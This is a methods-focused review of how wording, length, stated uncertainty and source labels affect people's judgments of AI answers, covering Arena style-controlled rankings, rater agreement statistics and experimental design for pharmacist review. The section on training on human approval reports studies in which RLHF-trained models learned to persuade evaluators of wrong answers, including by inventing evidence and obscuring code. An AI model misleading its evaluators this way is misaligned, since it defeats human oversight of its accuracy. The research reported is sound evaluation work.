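People were more confident in the AI's answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these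 figures correspond to a *d′* of about 0.14 and 0.25, which is very poor discrimination.

The researchers report a *Bayes factor* of 0.23 for this difference. A Bayes factor measures how well one hypothesis predicts the data relative to another. Here, the data are about four times as likely if length makes no difference to discrimination as if it does, which is moderate evidence for no effect. A p-value above 0.05 would be less informative, because it can simply mean that a study was too small.

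A longer explanation usually contains more reasons, so this experiment tests the combined effect of extra words and extra argument. The extra reasons do not appear to have been useful, because people did not get better at picking out the right answers. Readers might still reasonably expect a fuller explanation to be better supported.

The participants could do little to check the answers. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39% of the time. Length may matter less to reviewers who can check the answers.

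### Stated uncertainty

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) tested how people respond when an AI expresses uncertainty. In this preregistered experiment, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggested that they relied less on its wrong answers, though they still followed some of them. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

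Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the AI sounded in the experiment on length. The AI said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and people's confidence rose at each step, whichever model had written the explanation. The researchers assigned these phrases regardless of whether the answer was right, so people who relied on them were using a signal unrelated to accuracy. This probably lowered the AUC for all three lengths.

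They then estimated what would happen if the phrases reflected the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They kept only the existing responses where the phrase matched that confidence. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had seen the AI's ordinary explanations. The model's internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for people reading the ordinary explanations.

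This simulation used responses that people had already given, so a live test could turn out differently. The results still suggest that developers should make an AI's expressions of doubt match its chance of being wrong. Making all of its text more tentative would lower confidence in sound and unsound recommendations alike.

The hedges in Park and colleagues' experiment made less difference, raising error reports by 3.4 percentage points compared with neutral wording, well within the margin of error. A "perhaps" in the middle of an argument may be easier to overlook than an opening statement that the AI is unsure of its answer. The two experiments also addressed different questions, so comparing them can't settle which kind of hedge works better.

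### Style in public rankings

Public comparison sites collect votes on a much larger scale than any of these experiments. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two models and votes for one. Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these sites, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. It turns votes into a ranking with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each AI model a strength $\beta$ and assumes that

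$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If two models are equally strong, each wins half the time. If one model's strength is 0.5 higher, it wins about 62% of the time. The site estimates the strengths by finding the values that best fit the votes.

A model could earn a high strength because voters like long replies. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site tried to separate this from the quality of the content by adding style to the formula:

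$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big), \qquad z_s = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{s,A} - f_{s,B}}{f_{s,A} + f_{s,B}}\right)$$

Here $f_{s,A}$ is the amount of style feature $s$ in A's reply, such as its length or its number of lists, and $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520.

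LMSYS estimated the coefficients with length and formatting together, and then with each alone:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If "normalize" means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, a reply that is one standard deviation longer than its rival's wins about 56% of the time when everything else is equal. That is a modest advantage in one vote, but it can matter in a ranking where many models are close together. These are the changes in rank for four models:

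| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS calls length the dominant style factor, and length does have the largest coefficient. But Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the adjustment for formatting than from the adjustment for length. How much an adjustment changes a model's standing depends on both the size of the coefficient and how unusual the model's style is.

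The figures describe the models and voters of August 2024, and the site has since changed its method. In 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* also adjusted the ranking for the number of emojis in a reply and its emotional tone, which another AI model classified. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

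According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style had different effects on search results than on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the site returned to the plain formula for its search ranking. In May 2026, it started counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary conversations with one model. It added two more terms for these votes to adjust for people's preference for the reply on the left and for models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Other sites use similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

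### Why votes cannot show that style caused a preference

A positive coefficient for length means that longer replies tend to win, but not necessarily because they are longer. The strength $\beta$ represents how good a model's replies are in general, and no term in the formula represents the quality of an individual reply. If a model's longer replies are also its better ones, the length coefficient reflects that difference in quality.

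Suppose two equally good models answer physics questions. In each comparison, one writes out its working and gets the right answer in 400 words, while the other gives a wrong answer in 100 words. Each model is correct half the time. Voters check the answers and pick the correct reply 70% of the time, so the longer reply wins 70% of the comparisons. The regression therefore gives length a large positive coefficient, although no voter considered it. The adjustment would then penalise any model that usually shows its working.

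The coefficient can also understate how much people like long replies. If models pad their replies when they don't know the answer, voters may like the length but dislike the mistakes, and the two effects partly cancel out.

The formatting coefficients show a milder version of the problem. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is included, presumably because long replies tend to contain more lists. Adding a measure of accuracy could reduce the length coefficient in the same way, but the site doesn't have one for most requests.

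LMSYS acknowledges that some things, such as step-by-step reasoning, could make a reply both longer and better. It said it hoped to run randomised trials, which would solve this problem by assigning different styles to the same content. *Sentiment Control* also describes its own analysis as observational. It found that very negative replies beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask the model to insult them. Style is hard to separate from content in these cases, because a user who writes "Roast me" is asking for a rude reply.

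### When a preference for good writing is a bias

Clear writing is useful in itself, so whether an effect of wording is a bias depends on the question that people were answering.

| What people judged | Study | Is an effect of wording a bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply is factually wrong | Hosking and colleagues | Yes, if the facts are the same |
| Whether the reasoning contains an error | Park and colleagues | Yes |
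| How likely the answer is to be right | Steyvers and colleagues | Yes, unless the wording is a sign of accuracy |
| How happy a user would be with the reply | Hosking and colleagues | Not in itself |
| Which of two replies is better | Arena | Not in itself |

Arena's voters choose the reply they prefer, and they may reasonably prefer the friendlier one. Readers are mistaken if they treat the resulting ranking as a list of which models are most often right. LMSYS's adjusted ranking removes the effect of length, but it still measures preference rather than accuracy.

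Wording can have a legitimate effect on reviewers' judgments even when they are judging whether a recommendation is true. If a recommendation gives the date of the kidney test in its first sentence rather than in the third paragraph, pharmacists should catch more of the recommendations that rest on old results. They would accept fewer unsound recommendations and about as many sound ones. A bias, by contrast, makes people more willing to accept a recommendation without helping them tell whether it is sound. The longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment had this effect.

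The evidence suggests that overall ratings of usefulness don't fully account for errors, even though usefulness can be taken to include accuracy. Hosking and colleagues compared crowd workers' overall scores with the errors that another group had marked in the same outputs. A refusal to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The crowd workers may not have minded the errors, but it seems more likely that they hadn't noticed them, since they would probably have been less happy with a reply they knew was wrong.

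### Training on human approval

A model trained on people's ratings can learn to use whatever wording wins their approval. In Hosking and colleagues' data, a reply's assertiveness and its overall quality score had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't establish that assertiveness raised the scores, since good replies may also come across as more assertive. But the error labels suggest that training on the crowd's labels would reward the authoritative style, even though its factual error rate was about twice that of the cautious style by the researchers' count.

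Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that this had already happened. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), seemed more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. Command 52B, from Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked, seemed the least assertive. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because the models differ in size, training data and developer. Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, though by a different method.

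Later in 2024, Wen and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, comparing the same models before and after training on human feedback. The models answered questions about long passages and solved programming problems, and people had only a few minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

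Better prose only partly explains this. The trained models sometimes selected or invented evidence to defend a wrong answer, and some of their programs became harder to read while still passing the simple tests that people ran. Training on approval can therefore make text less fluent if that helps hide errors. The result also depends on the time limit. People with enough time to check the answers properly would have approved fewer wrong ones, so training would have rewarded these habits less.

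In April 2025, Meta showed that a developer can tune a model to win votes. Its experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena, which later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen on the site, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The episode doesn't show how Meta produced the expressive style, which its developers may have chosen deliberately. But people who chose Llama 4 because of its ranking got a model that wrote differently from the ranked version.

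In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much training changes a model's general writing style. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models that developers had trained further to act as assistants. Both continued the same human-written openings, and the researchers kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% of the assistants' texts and 2.9% of the base models' texts.

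So most of what these detectors detect as AI style comes from the later training. They may overestimate the change if their makers developed them mainly with text from assistants. They also measure how recognisable the style is, not how fluent or persuasive it is.

Anand and colleagues then looked for the style in the models' internal activity. They averaged this activity for each assistant and its base model, took the difference, and removed that component while the assistant wrote. For 8 of 11 models, this lowered Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 percentage points. They judged that the texts stayed relevant and coherent, which suggests that much of the style can change without ruining the content. They did not measure whether each claim stayed the same, so this method can't yet supply the matched versions that an experiment on wording needs.

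The later training usually combines human ratings, example conversations that developers wrote or selected, and sometimes automatic scoring. Anand and colleagues studied the combined effect of these methods, so their results don't show how much of the style comes from human approval. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one would learn from human ratings.

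## Separating agreement, deference and wording in one study

When polished wording sways several reviewers at once, their verdicts become more alike. A study that reported only their agreement would appear to show an improvement, even if the reviewers were accepting more errors. Accuracy and overreliance rates are also incomplete measures, as three invented pairs of pharmacists show. Each pair reviews the hospital panel's 80 sound and 20 unsound recommendations, half of each kind written in polished prose.

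### Three pairs with the same accuracy

In the *independent pair*, each pharmacist judges every recommendation alone and is right about 80% of the sound items and 80% of the unsound ones. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so raw agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Each accepts 64 sound items and 4 unsound ones, or 68 of the 100 items. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.565, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565), or 0.26.

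The *polish-led pair* accept every polished recommendation and judge the plain ones as the independent pair do. They agree on all 50 polished items and on 68% of the 50 plain ones, so raw agreement is 0.84. Each accepts 50 polished and 34 plain items, so chance agreement is 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.731 and kappa is 0.109 / 0.269, or 0.40. Each judges 40 of the polished items and 40 of the plain ones correctly, so accuracy is still 80%. But each accepts all 10 unsound polished items and 2 of the 10 unsound plain ones, or 60% of the unsound items.

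In the *random pair*, each pharmacist independently picks half of the items at random, accepts them unread and judges the rest. Each accepts a sound item with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and an unsound one with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the sound items and 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the unsound ones, or 76% overall. Each again accepts 84 items, so chance agreement is 0.731 and kappa is 0.029 / 0.269, or 0.11.

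| | Independent pair | Polish-led pair | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy of each pharmacist | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unsound items each accepts, of 20 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Of these, plain and polished | 2 and 2 | 2 and 10 | 6 and 6 |
| Unsound items both accept, on average | 0.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

Accuracy is the same for all three pairs. Kappa is highest for the polish-led pair, who let through three times as many errors as the independent pair. The overreliance rate reveals that problem but doesn't separate the polish-led pair from the random pair, and the two pairs need different help. Only splitting the unsound items by wording shows the cause. If the hospital required two approvals, fewer than one error in 20 would get past the independent pair, but about half would get past the polish-led pair because its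 members share a bias (bottom row).

Low agreement limits how accurate reviewers can be, and *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) gives a formula for the ceiling. If one reviewer being right never makes another less likely to be right, then for *K* reviewers

$$\text{average accuracy} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} P(i \text{ and } j \text{ agree})}$$

where each reviewer also counts as agreeing with themselves. The reason is that two reviewers agree whenever both are right, which under this assumption happens at least as often as the product of their accuracies. The ceiling is 92% for the independent pair and 96% for the polish-led pair, although both are 80% accurate. There is no matching floor. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, therefore treats agreement as having two possible explanations, a correct label or a bias that the judges share.

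Shared errors also appear in real data. In a cancer diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Their majority votes were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been independent. AI help during the task made people's remaining errors less alike, so advice doesn't always push reviewers toward the same mistakes.

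### Crossing support with wording

To tell the three pairs apart, a study has to vary support and wording separately and collect several verdicts on each version.

Suppose researchers prepare 40 cases, each with a recommendation to change a dose. They write two patient records for each case, one in which last week's test supports the change and one in which it contradicts it. They also write each recommendation in both plain and polished words, which makes four versions of each case. A recommendation that the record contradicts is unsound as well as weakly supported. Each pharmacist sees every case once, with ten cases in each version. The researchers rotate the versions so that a quarter of the pharmacists see each version of a case, which prevents difficult cases from collecting in one condition.

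Another group of pharmacists sees the same records without a recommendation and decides whether to change the dose. Suppose this group makes the wrong change in 15% of the weak-support cases, while pharmacists who see the AI's recommendation accept that change in 20% of those cases when the wording is plain and 50% when it is polished. The plain recommendation then adds 5 percentage points of error, and the polished wording adds another 30.

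A logistic regression can estimate these effects together:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{accept}) = b_0 + b_1 S + b_2 W + b_3 SW + u_r + w_r W + v_i$$

The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). *S* is 1 for strong support and 0 for weak, and *W* is 1 for polished wording and 0 for plain. The terms $u_r$ and $w_r$ are specific to reviewer *r*, and $v_i$ is specific to case *i*.

The first four coefficients describe a typical reviewer and a typical case. If $b_0$ is −1.39, the reviewer accepts 20% of plainly worded recommendations with weak support. If $b_1$ is 2.77, strong support raises that to 80%, so $b_1$ measures discrimination, or how well the reviewer tells strong support from weak, when the wording is plain. The coefficient $b_2$ is the effect of polished wording on acceptance of weakly supported recommendations, and therefore on overreliance. With polished wording, discrimination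 becomes $b_1 + b_3$, so $b_3$ measures how much polish improves or worsens it.

| Possible effect of polish | Weak: plain → polished | Strong: plain → polished | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People accept everything more readily | 20% → 50% | 80% → 94% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Weak support becomes harder to notice | 20% → 50% | 80% → 80% | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| Support becomes easier to check | 20% → 15% | 80% → 90% | −0.35 | 1.16 |

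Clear writing, such as putting the date of the kidney test in the first sentence, should produce the pattern in the bottom row. In the top row, polished wording raises acceptance by 30 percentage points when support is weak and 14 when it is strong, even though $b_3$ is zero. This happens because the same change in logits corresponds to fewer percentage points near 0% or 100%. Researchers should therefore publish the four percentages as well as the coefficients.

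The term $u_r$ is a reviewer's general readiness to accept recommendations. Differences in it cause disagreement even when reviewers notice the same things. In *BAIT* (2026), a study of bias in news articles, one annotator marked negativity bias in 24 of 50 articles and the other in 11, which suggests that they applied different thresholds.

The term $w_r$ is a reviewer's own response to polish. Suppose $b_2$ is 1.39, but polish has twice that effect on one pharmacist and none on her colleague. Both accept 20% of the weakly supported recommendations when the wording is plain. When it is polished, she accepts 80% and he still accepts 20%. If they judge independently, they agree on 68% of the plain versions but only 32% of the polished ones. A researcher who averaged their verdicts on the polished versions would find 50% acceptance and miss that polish had no effect on him. Polish can therefore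 raise or lower agreement, depending on whether it affects all reviewers alike.

The case term $v_i$ accounts for recommendations that are easy or hard to judge in any version. The researchers can also let the effect of polish vary between cases, which helps them find rewrites that went wrong. If reviewers accept every polished item, as the polish-led pair do, $b_2$ has no finite estimate, and the researchers need a method that limits extreme values, such as a Bayesian model with a moderate prior.

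### Rewriting can change the content

The design fails if the polished version contains different facts. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in reward models, the programs that predict people's ratings during AI training. When they asked GPT-4o to change only one property of a text, it nearly always corrected the typing errors too. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then mix the effect of the property with that of the corrections.

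Their remedy is to rewrite each note twice. In the pharmacy, a language model would turn a plain note into polished prose, then turn that back into a plain note. Reviewers would see one of the two rewrites and never the original. If the model drops a warning about dialysis in the first step, both versions lack it, so the omission can't explain a difference between them.

The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and that their effects on the rating are additive. This assumption could fail here because a model may well omit details from clipped notes that it keeps in longer prose. Reber and colleagues tested the method on automated scores, not on human reviewers. The researchers would still need pharmacists who don't know the hypothesis to list the facts, doses and warnings in each version. They should discard pairs whose lists differ and check that the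 sound recommendations are still sound. Other readers can rate fluency and assertiveness to check that the rewrite changed one without changing the other.

### Source labels

Reviewers also respond to who they think wrote a text. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people 32 news comments each, half of which contained a logical fallacy. They randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. Four groups read that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and the fifth saw no label. The comments were the same across the labels. Participants rated the logical accuracy of each comment from 1 to 5.

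People rated the fallacious comments at 3.35 on average under the human label, 3.37 under "human with AI assistance", 2.53 under the AI label, 2.59 under "AI with human assistance" and 2.40 without a label. They rated the sound comments at about 3.84 in every condition. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was therefore about 1.4 points without a label but only 0.5 with the human label. In the crossed design this is an interaction, because the label changed how far people's ratings separated sound from fallacious comments. A general boost would have raised the ratings of sound comments too.

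The result held among the 415 people who correctly recalled their label. People who saw either human-led label also finished about three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign of shallower reading. Unlabelled comments did no better than those with an AI label, which is odd because readers of a news site would presumably assume that a person had written them.

A stranger's comment on the news and a hospital's software have different reputations, which may explain why this seems to contradict the studies in which people defer to machines. A study of wording should give every version the same label, preferably the one that reviewers would see at work. Even then, polished prose may lead some reviewers to suspect a different author, so it is worth asking them at the end who they thought wrote the recommendations.

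### How often the AI is wrong

Half of the comments in that experiment were fallacious, which Nahar and colleagues acknowledge is probably a higher share than people meet in practice. Many experiments on reliance also use about 50% wrong advice because it provides plenty of errors to study, but such a high error rate can make overreliance look much rarer than it is in the workplace.

A reviewer who rarely meets an error has good reason to accept more readily. For example, a pharmacist might tell sound from unsound items as well as the independent pair (a *d′* of 1.68) and want to be right as often as possible. Under the usual signal detection model, she should accept 20% of the unsound items when half of all items are unsound, 49% when a fifth are, and 82% when one in twenty is. An experiment with half unsound items could therefore measure her overreliance at 20%, even though she would accept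 82% of the errors on a ward where one item in twenty is unsound, with the same skill.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found a similar pattern when students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. Students were more likely to miss cancerous cells when these were rare. Even when the researchers had told them that only 10% of the images showed cancer, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

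Adding people made this worse. With seven judgments per image, the majority missed more of the rare cancers than a single student did. If three people each have a probability *p* of being right and judge independently, their majority is right with a probability of

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. A majority vote only helps with items that most people get right.

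The mix of practice items also affects what reviewers miss. In a field experiment on a platform for labelling medical images, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the unlabelled images but varied their share among the images that came with feedback. Workers missed fewer cancers when that share was 50% than when it was 20%. Training a study's reviewers on balanced examples may therefore make them more vigilant.

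A high error rate can be realistic in some workflows. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI passed only its least confident answers to people, and it was wrong on 76 of those 122 items. Showing people the AI's suggestions helped them on the items it had right but did not meaningfully help on the others. This setup is a fair test of a system that refers only its doubtful cases, but not of a pharmacy where every recommendation needs a person's approval.

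In the crossed design, half of each pharmacist's 40 cases have weak support. Adding 60 ordinary sound recommendations, half of them polished, would lower the unsound share to 20%. Lowering it to 5% with the same number of unsound cases would take 400 items per pharmacist, so researchers who want that much realism need more pharmacists, with fewer unsound cases each.

### Enough reviewers and enough items

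In a study with few reviewers, their personal tastes can look like a general effect. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated texts from several AI systems and gave average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. An F-test compares the variation between systems with some measure of noise. The systems seemed to differ clearly when the noise was the leftover variation in single ratings (F = 18.62), but not when it was the annotators' disagreement about which systems were better (F = 0.59, p = 0.76), so three other annotators could have favored a different system.

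Without $w_r$, a model of the crossed design treats 40 verdicts from one pharmacist almost as if they came from 40 people, and will make the effect of polish look too certain. Accounting for raters' habits can require more raters. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracked those habits from item to item, the best number of raters per item on one dataset rose from 40 to 100.

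*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise reports that a fixed budget can produce more repeatable comparisons between two AI models if researchers collect fewer items and more responses to each, sometimes as many as 100. That advice has limited use for the hospital panel, which has only ten unsound polished recommendations. Even if a thousand pharmacists judged those ten, researchers would learn little about how pharmacists would judge others of the same kind. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can simulate data from the regression with different numbers of cases and reviewers to see which combination detects an effect of the size they care about.

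### Reference answers with the same bias

The people who set the reference answers may also prefer polished writing. Suppose the senior pharmacists on the expert panel judge every plain recommendation correctly but approve every polished one. The ten unsound polished items then count as sound. The polish-led pair match the reference on all 50 polished items and 40 of the plain ones, so their measured accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Their measured overreliance falls from 60% to 20%, because only the ten unsound plain items still count as errors. The measured accuracy of the independent pair, who correctly rejected most of the unsound polished items, drops to 74%, so the polish-led pair appear to be the better reviewers.

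More data wouldn't correct this. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for replacing human annotators with AI, acknowledges that shared errors limit every test based on human labels, since a model that repeats people's mistakes will agree with their labels. The crossed design avoids much of the problem because the researchers decide what the record contains before anyone writes the polished version. If a study needs experts to set the reference answers, the experts should work from the records or plain notes.

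Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much real results can depend on the reference labels. They asked 51 high school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI trained on labels from a public repository. By the repository's labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002). A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and classed 23 as indeterminate. On the remaining 27, the AI raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, an increase that was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178).

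The published shares imply that students accepted 52% of the AI's wrong answers when the repository's labels determined which answers were wrong, and 35% when the new labels did. A little over half of the drop in the study's own overreliance measure came from leaving out the images that the radiology panel found indeterminate, and the rest came from the changed labels. The AI's apparent benefit was largest on those indeterminate images, where it steered students toward the labels it was trained on.

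The new grades aren't clearly closer to the truth, because the panel's kappa before discussion was only 0.18 on the full grading scale. Baltay and colleagues claim only that the conclusions differed between two expert references, which the data support.

### Agreement on convincing errors

Two recent studies show how hard it is to interpret agreement without a crossed design. In *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) asked six language models for Persian idioms and proverbs. Two native speakers marked each output as correct, as a real expression with the wrong meaning, or as a fabrication. Hosseini and colleagues report that the annotators tended to agree less about the stronger models because these models' errors are plausible enough to be hard to judge. The table gives their figures for translating English idioms.

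| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4.5% | 94.0% | 95.9% | 0.58 |
| Gemma3-27B | 15.0% | 76.0% | 89.1% | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5% | 62.0% | 88.1% | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.0% | 56.0% | 92.2% | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.0% | 31.0% | 91.2% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 25.0% | 90.2% | 0.80 |

These figures are weak evidence for the explanation, though it is plausible. Raw agreement was highest for Qwen3, but nearly all of its outputs were fabrications, so two annotators who usually chose that label would agree most of the time by chance. Agreement measured by kappa was lowest for Qwen3. From DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4.1, both measures fall as the models improve, but the two-point drop in raw agreement represents only about four outputs.

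In a second task, where models had to find an idiom for a given meaning, Hosseini and colleagues again report a kappa of 0.58 for Qwen3. But with the 94.0% raw agreement and 69.5% fabrications they also report, kappa should be about 0.87, slightly above the figure for GPT-4.1.

Annotator agreement across all of a model's answers also mixes correct answers with errors. If both annotators accept a fabricated proverb as real, that counts as agreement. A better test would present the same fabrications in natural and clumsy wording, and record how often annotators accept each version and how often they disagree.

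### Two models that agree more than two people

Raters in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) judged 90 astronomy research questions, some written by language models and others generated from fixed templates. They read abstracts of later papers and decided whether science had answered each question, partly addressed it, posed it again or ignored it. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.17 between two human raters and 0.60 between two language models from different companies, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions.

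Sampling error in the questions can't explain the gap, since the 95% intervals from the usual large-sample formula are about 0.03 to 0.31 for the people and 0.46 to 0.74 for the models. But there was only one pair of human raters. One was Mao, who is not an expert in the field and had a stake in the study, although he labelled without knowing which system had produced each question. The other was a hired professional team, counted as one rater. The two seem to have had different thresholds, since Mao marked 9 questions as ignored and the team marked 24. Two astronomers might have agreed much more.

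The models' agreement isn't evidence that they were right. Each had a kappa of only 0.21 with the professional team and 0.02 with Mao. The models may have detected something that the people missed, or they may share a way of interpreting the labels, just as the polish-led pair are both swayed by good prose. Without an independent reference answer, the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Mao blames the labels, which he thinks leave too much room for interpretation.

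Another of Mao's checks is more informative because it changes the evidence. He gave an older model, GPT-4.1, each question with abstracts he had retrieved for a different question. The share of questions it judged to have received some attention fell from 74% to 20%, so the model was using the evidence. But it still found a connection for one question in five, where there should have been none. The same swap would work with human reviewers, and it doesn't require them to agree.

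### A reporting checklist

Elangovan and colleagues cite an estimate that other researchers could repeat fewer than 5% of human evaluations of generated text. James asks authors to explain how they dealt with unbalanced labels, missing verdicts and uncertainty. For a study of how people review AI recommendations, a report should contain:

- The exact question and rubric, what reviewers could look up, how long they had and how the researchers paid them.
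- Who set the reference answers, what wording they saw, how far they agreed, and how the results change if the ambiguous items count differently.
- The share of unsound recommendations in the main task, in the practice items and in the workplace that the study is meant to represent, along with anything reviewers knew about it.
- The number of reviewers, items and verdicts per item, including how many unsound items appeared in each wording and how many verdicts are missing.
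- Every version of every recommendation, the instructions for rewriting, and the number of pairs that the researchers discarded because the facts differed.
- Independent ratings of fluency and assertiveness for each version, and its length.
- The source label that reviewers saw, whether they remembered it, and who they thought had written the text.
- Acceptance rates for all four combinations of support and wording, with the counts behind them.
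- The decisions of comparable people who saw the same cases without a recommendation.
- Counts of joint acceptances, joint rejections and splits, separately for sound and unsound items and for plain and polished wording, with an interval for any agreement coefficient.
- The full regression formula, including which effects vary between reviewers and between cases, and how widely reviewers differ in their response to polish.
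- How often reviewers changed their verdict when they saw an item again.
- Which hypotheses and analyses the researchers fixed before they saw the data.

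## Review procedures that reduce overreliance

A good review procedure helps reviewers distinguish sound recommendations from unsound ones, so that they accept fewer unsound ones without rejecting more sound ones. A procedure that only makes reviewers more reluctant to accept recommendations reduces overreliance, but it also leads them to reject more sound ones. For example, a hospital could eliminate overreliance by telling its pharmacists to reject every AI recommendation, but the AI would then be useless.

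A common remedy is to explain the AI's advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting re-arrest. Its estimates imply that seeing the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. The advice improved accuracy overall only because the AI was right 77% of the time.

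### Answering before the advice appears

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that its answer can't become the starting point for their own. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, an interface feature that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) claim that such features can reduce overreliance.

Berger and colleagues estimated how people treat advice that contradicts the answer they give on their own. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. In signal detection terms, they accepted 34% of the sound advice and 20% of the unsound advice, which gives a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. Few errors got through, but mainly because people rejected most advice of either kind.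 (The figures are rough, partly because in four of the datasets each person answered only with the advice or only without it, so the researchers had to infer switching by comparing the two groups.)

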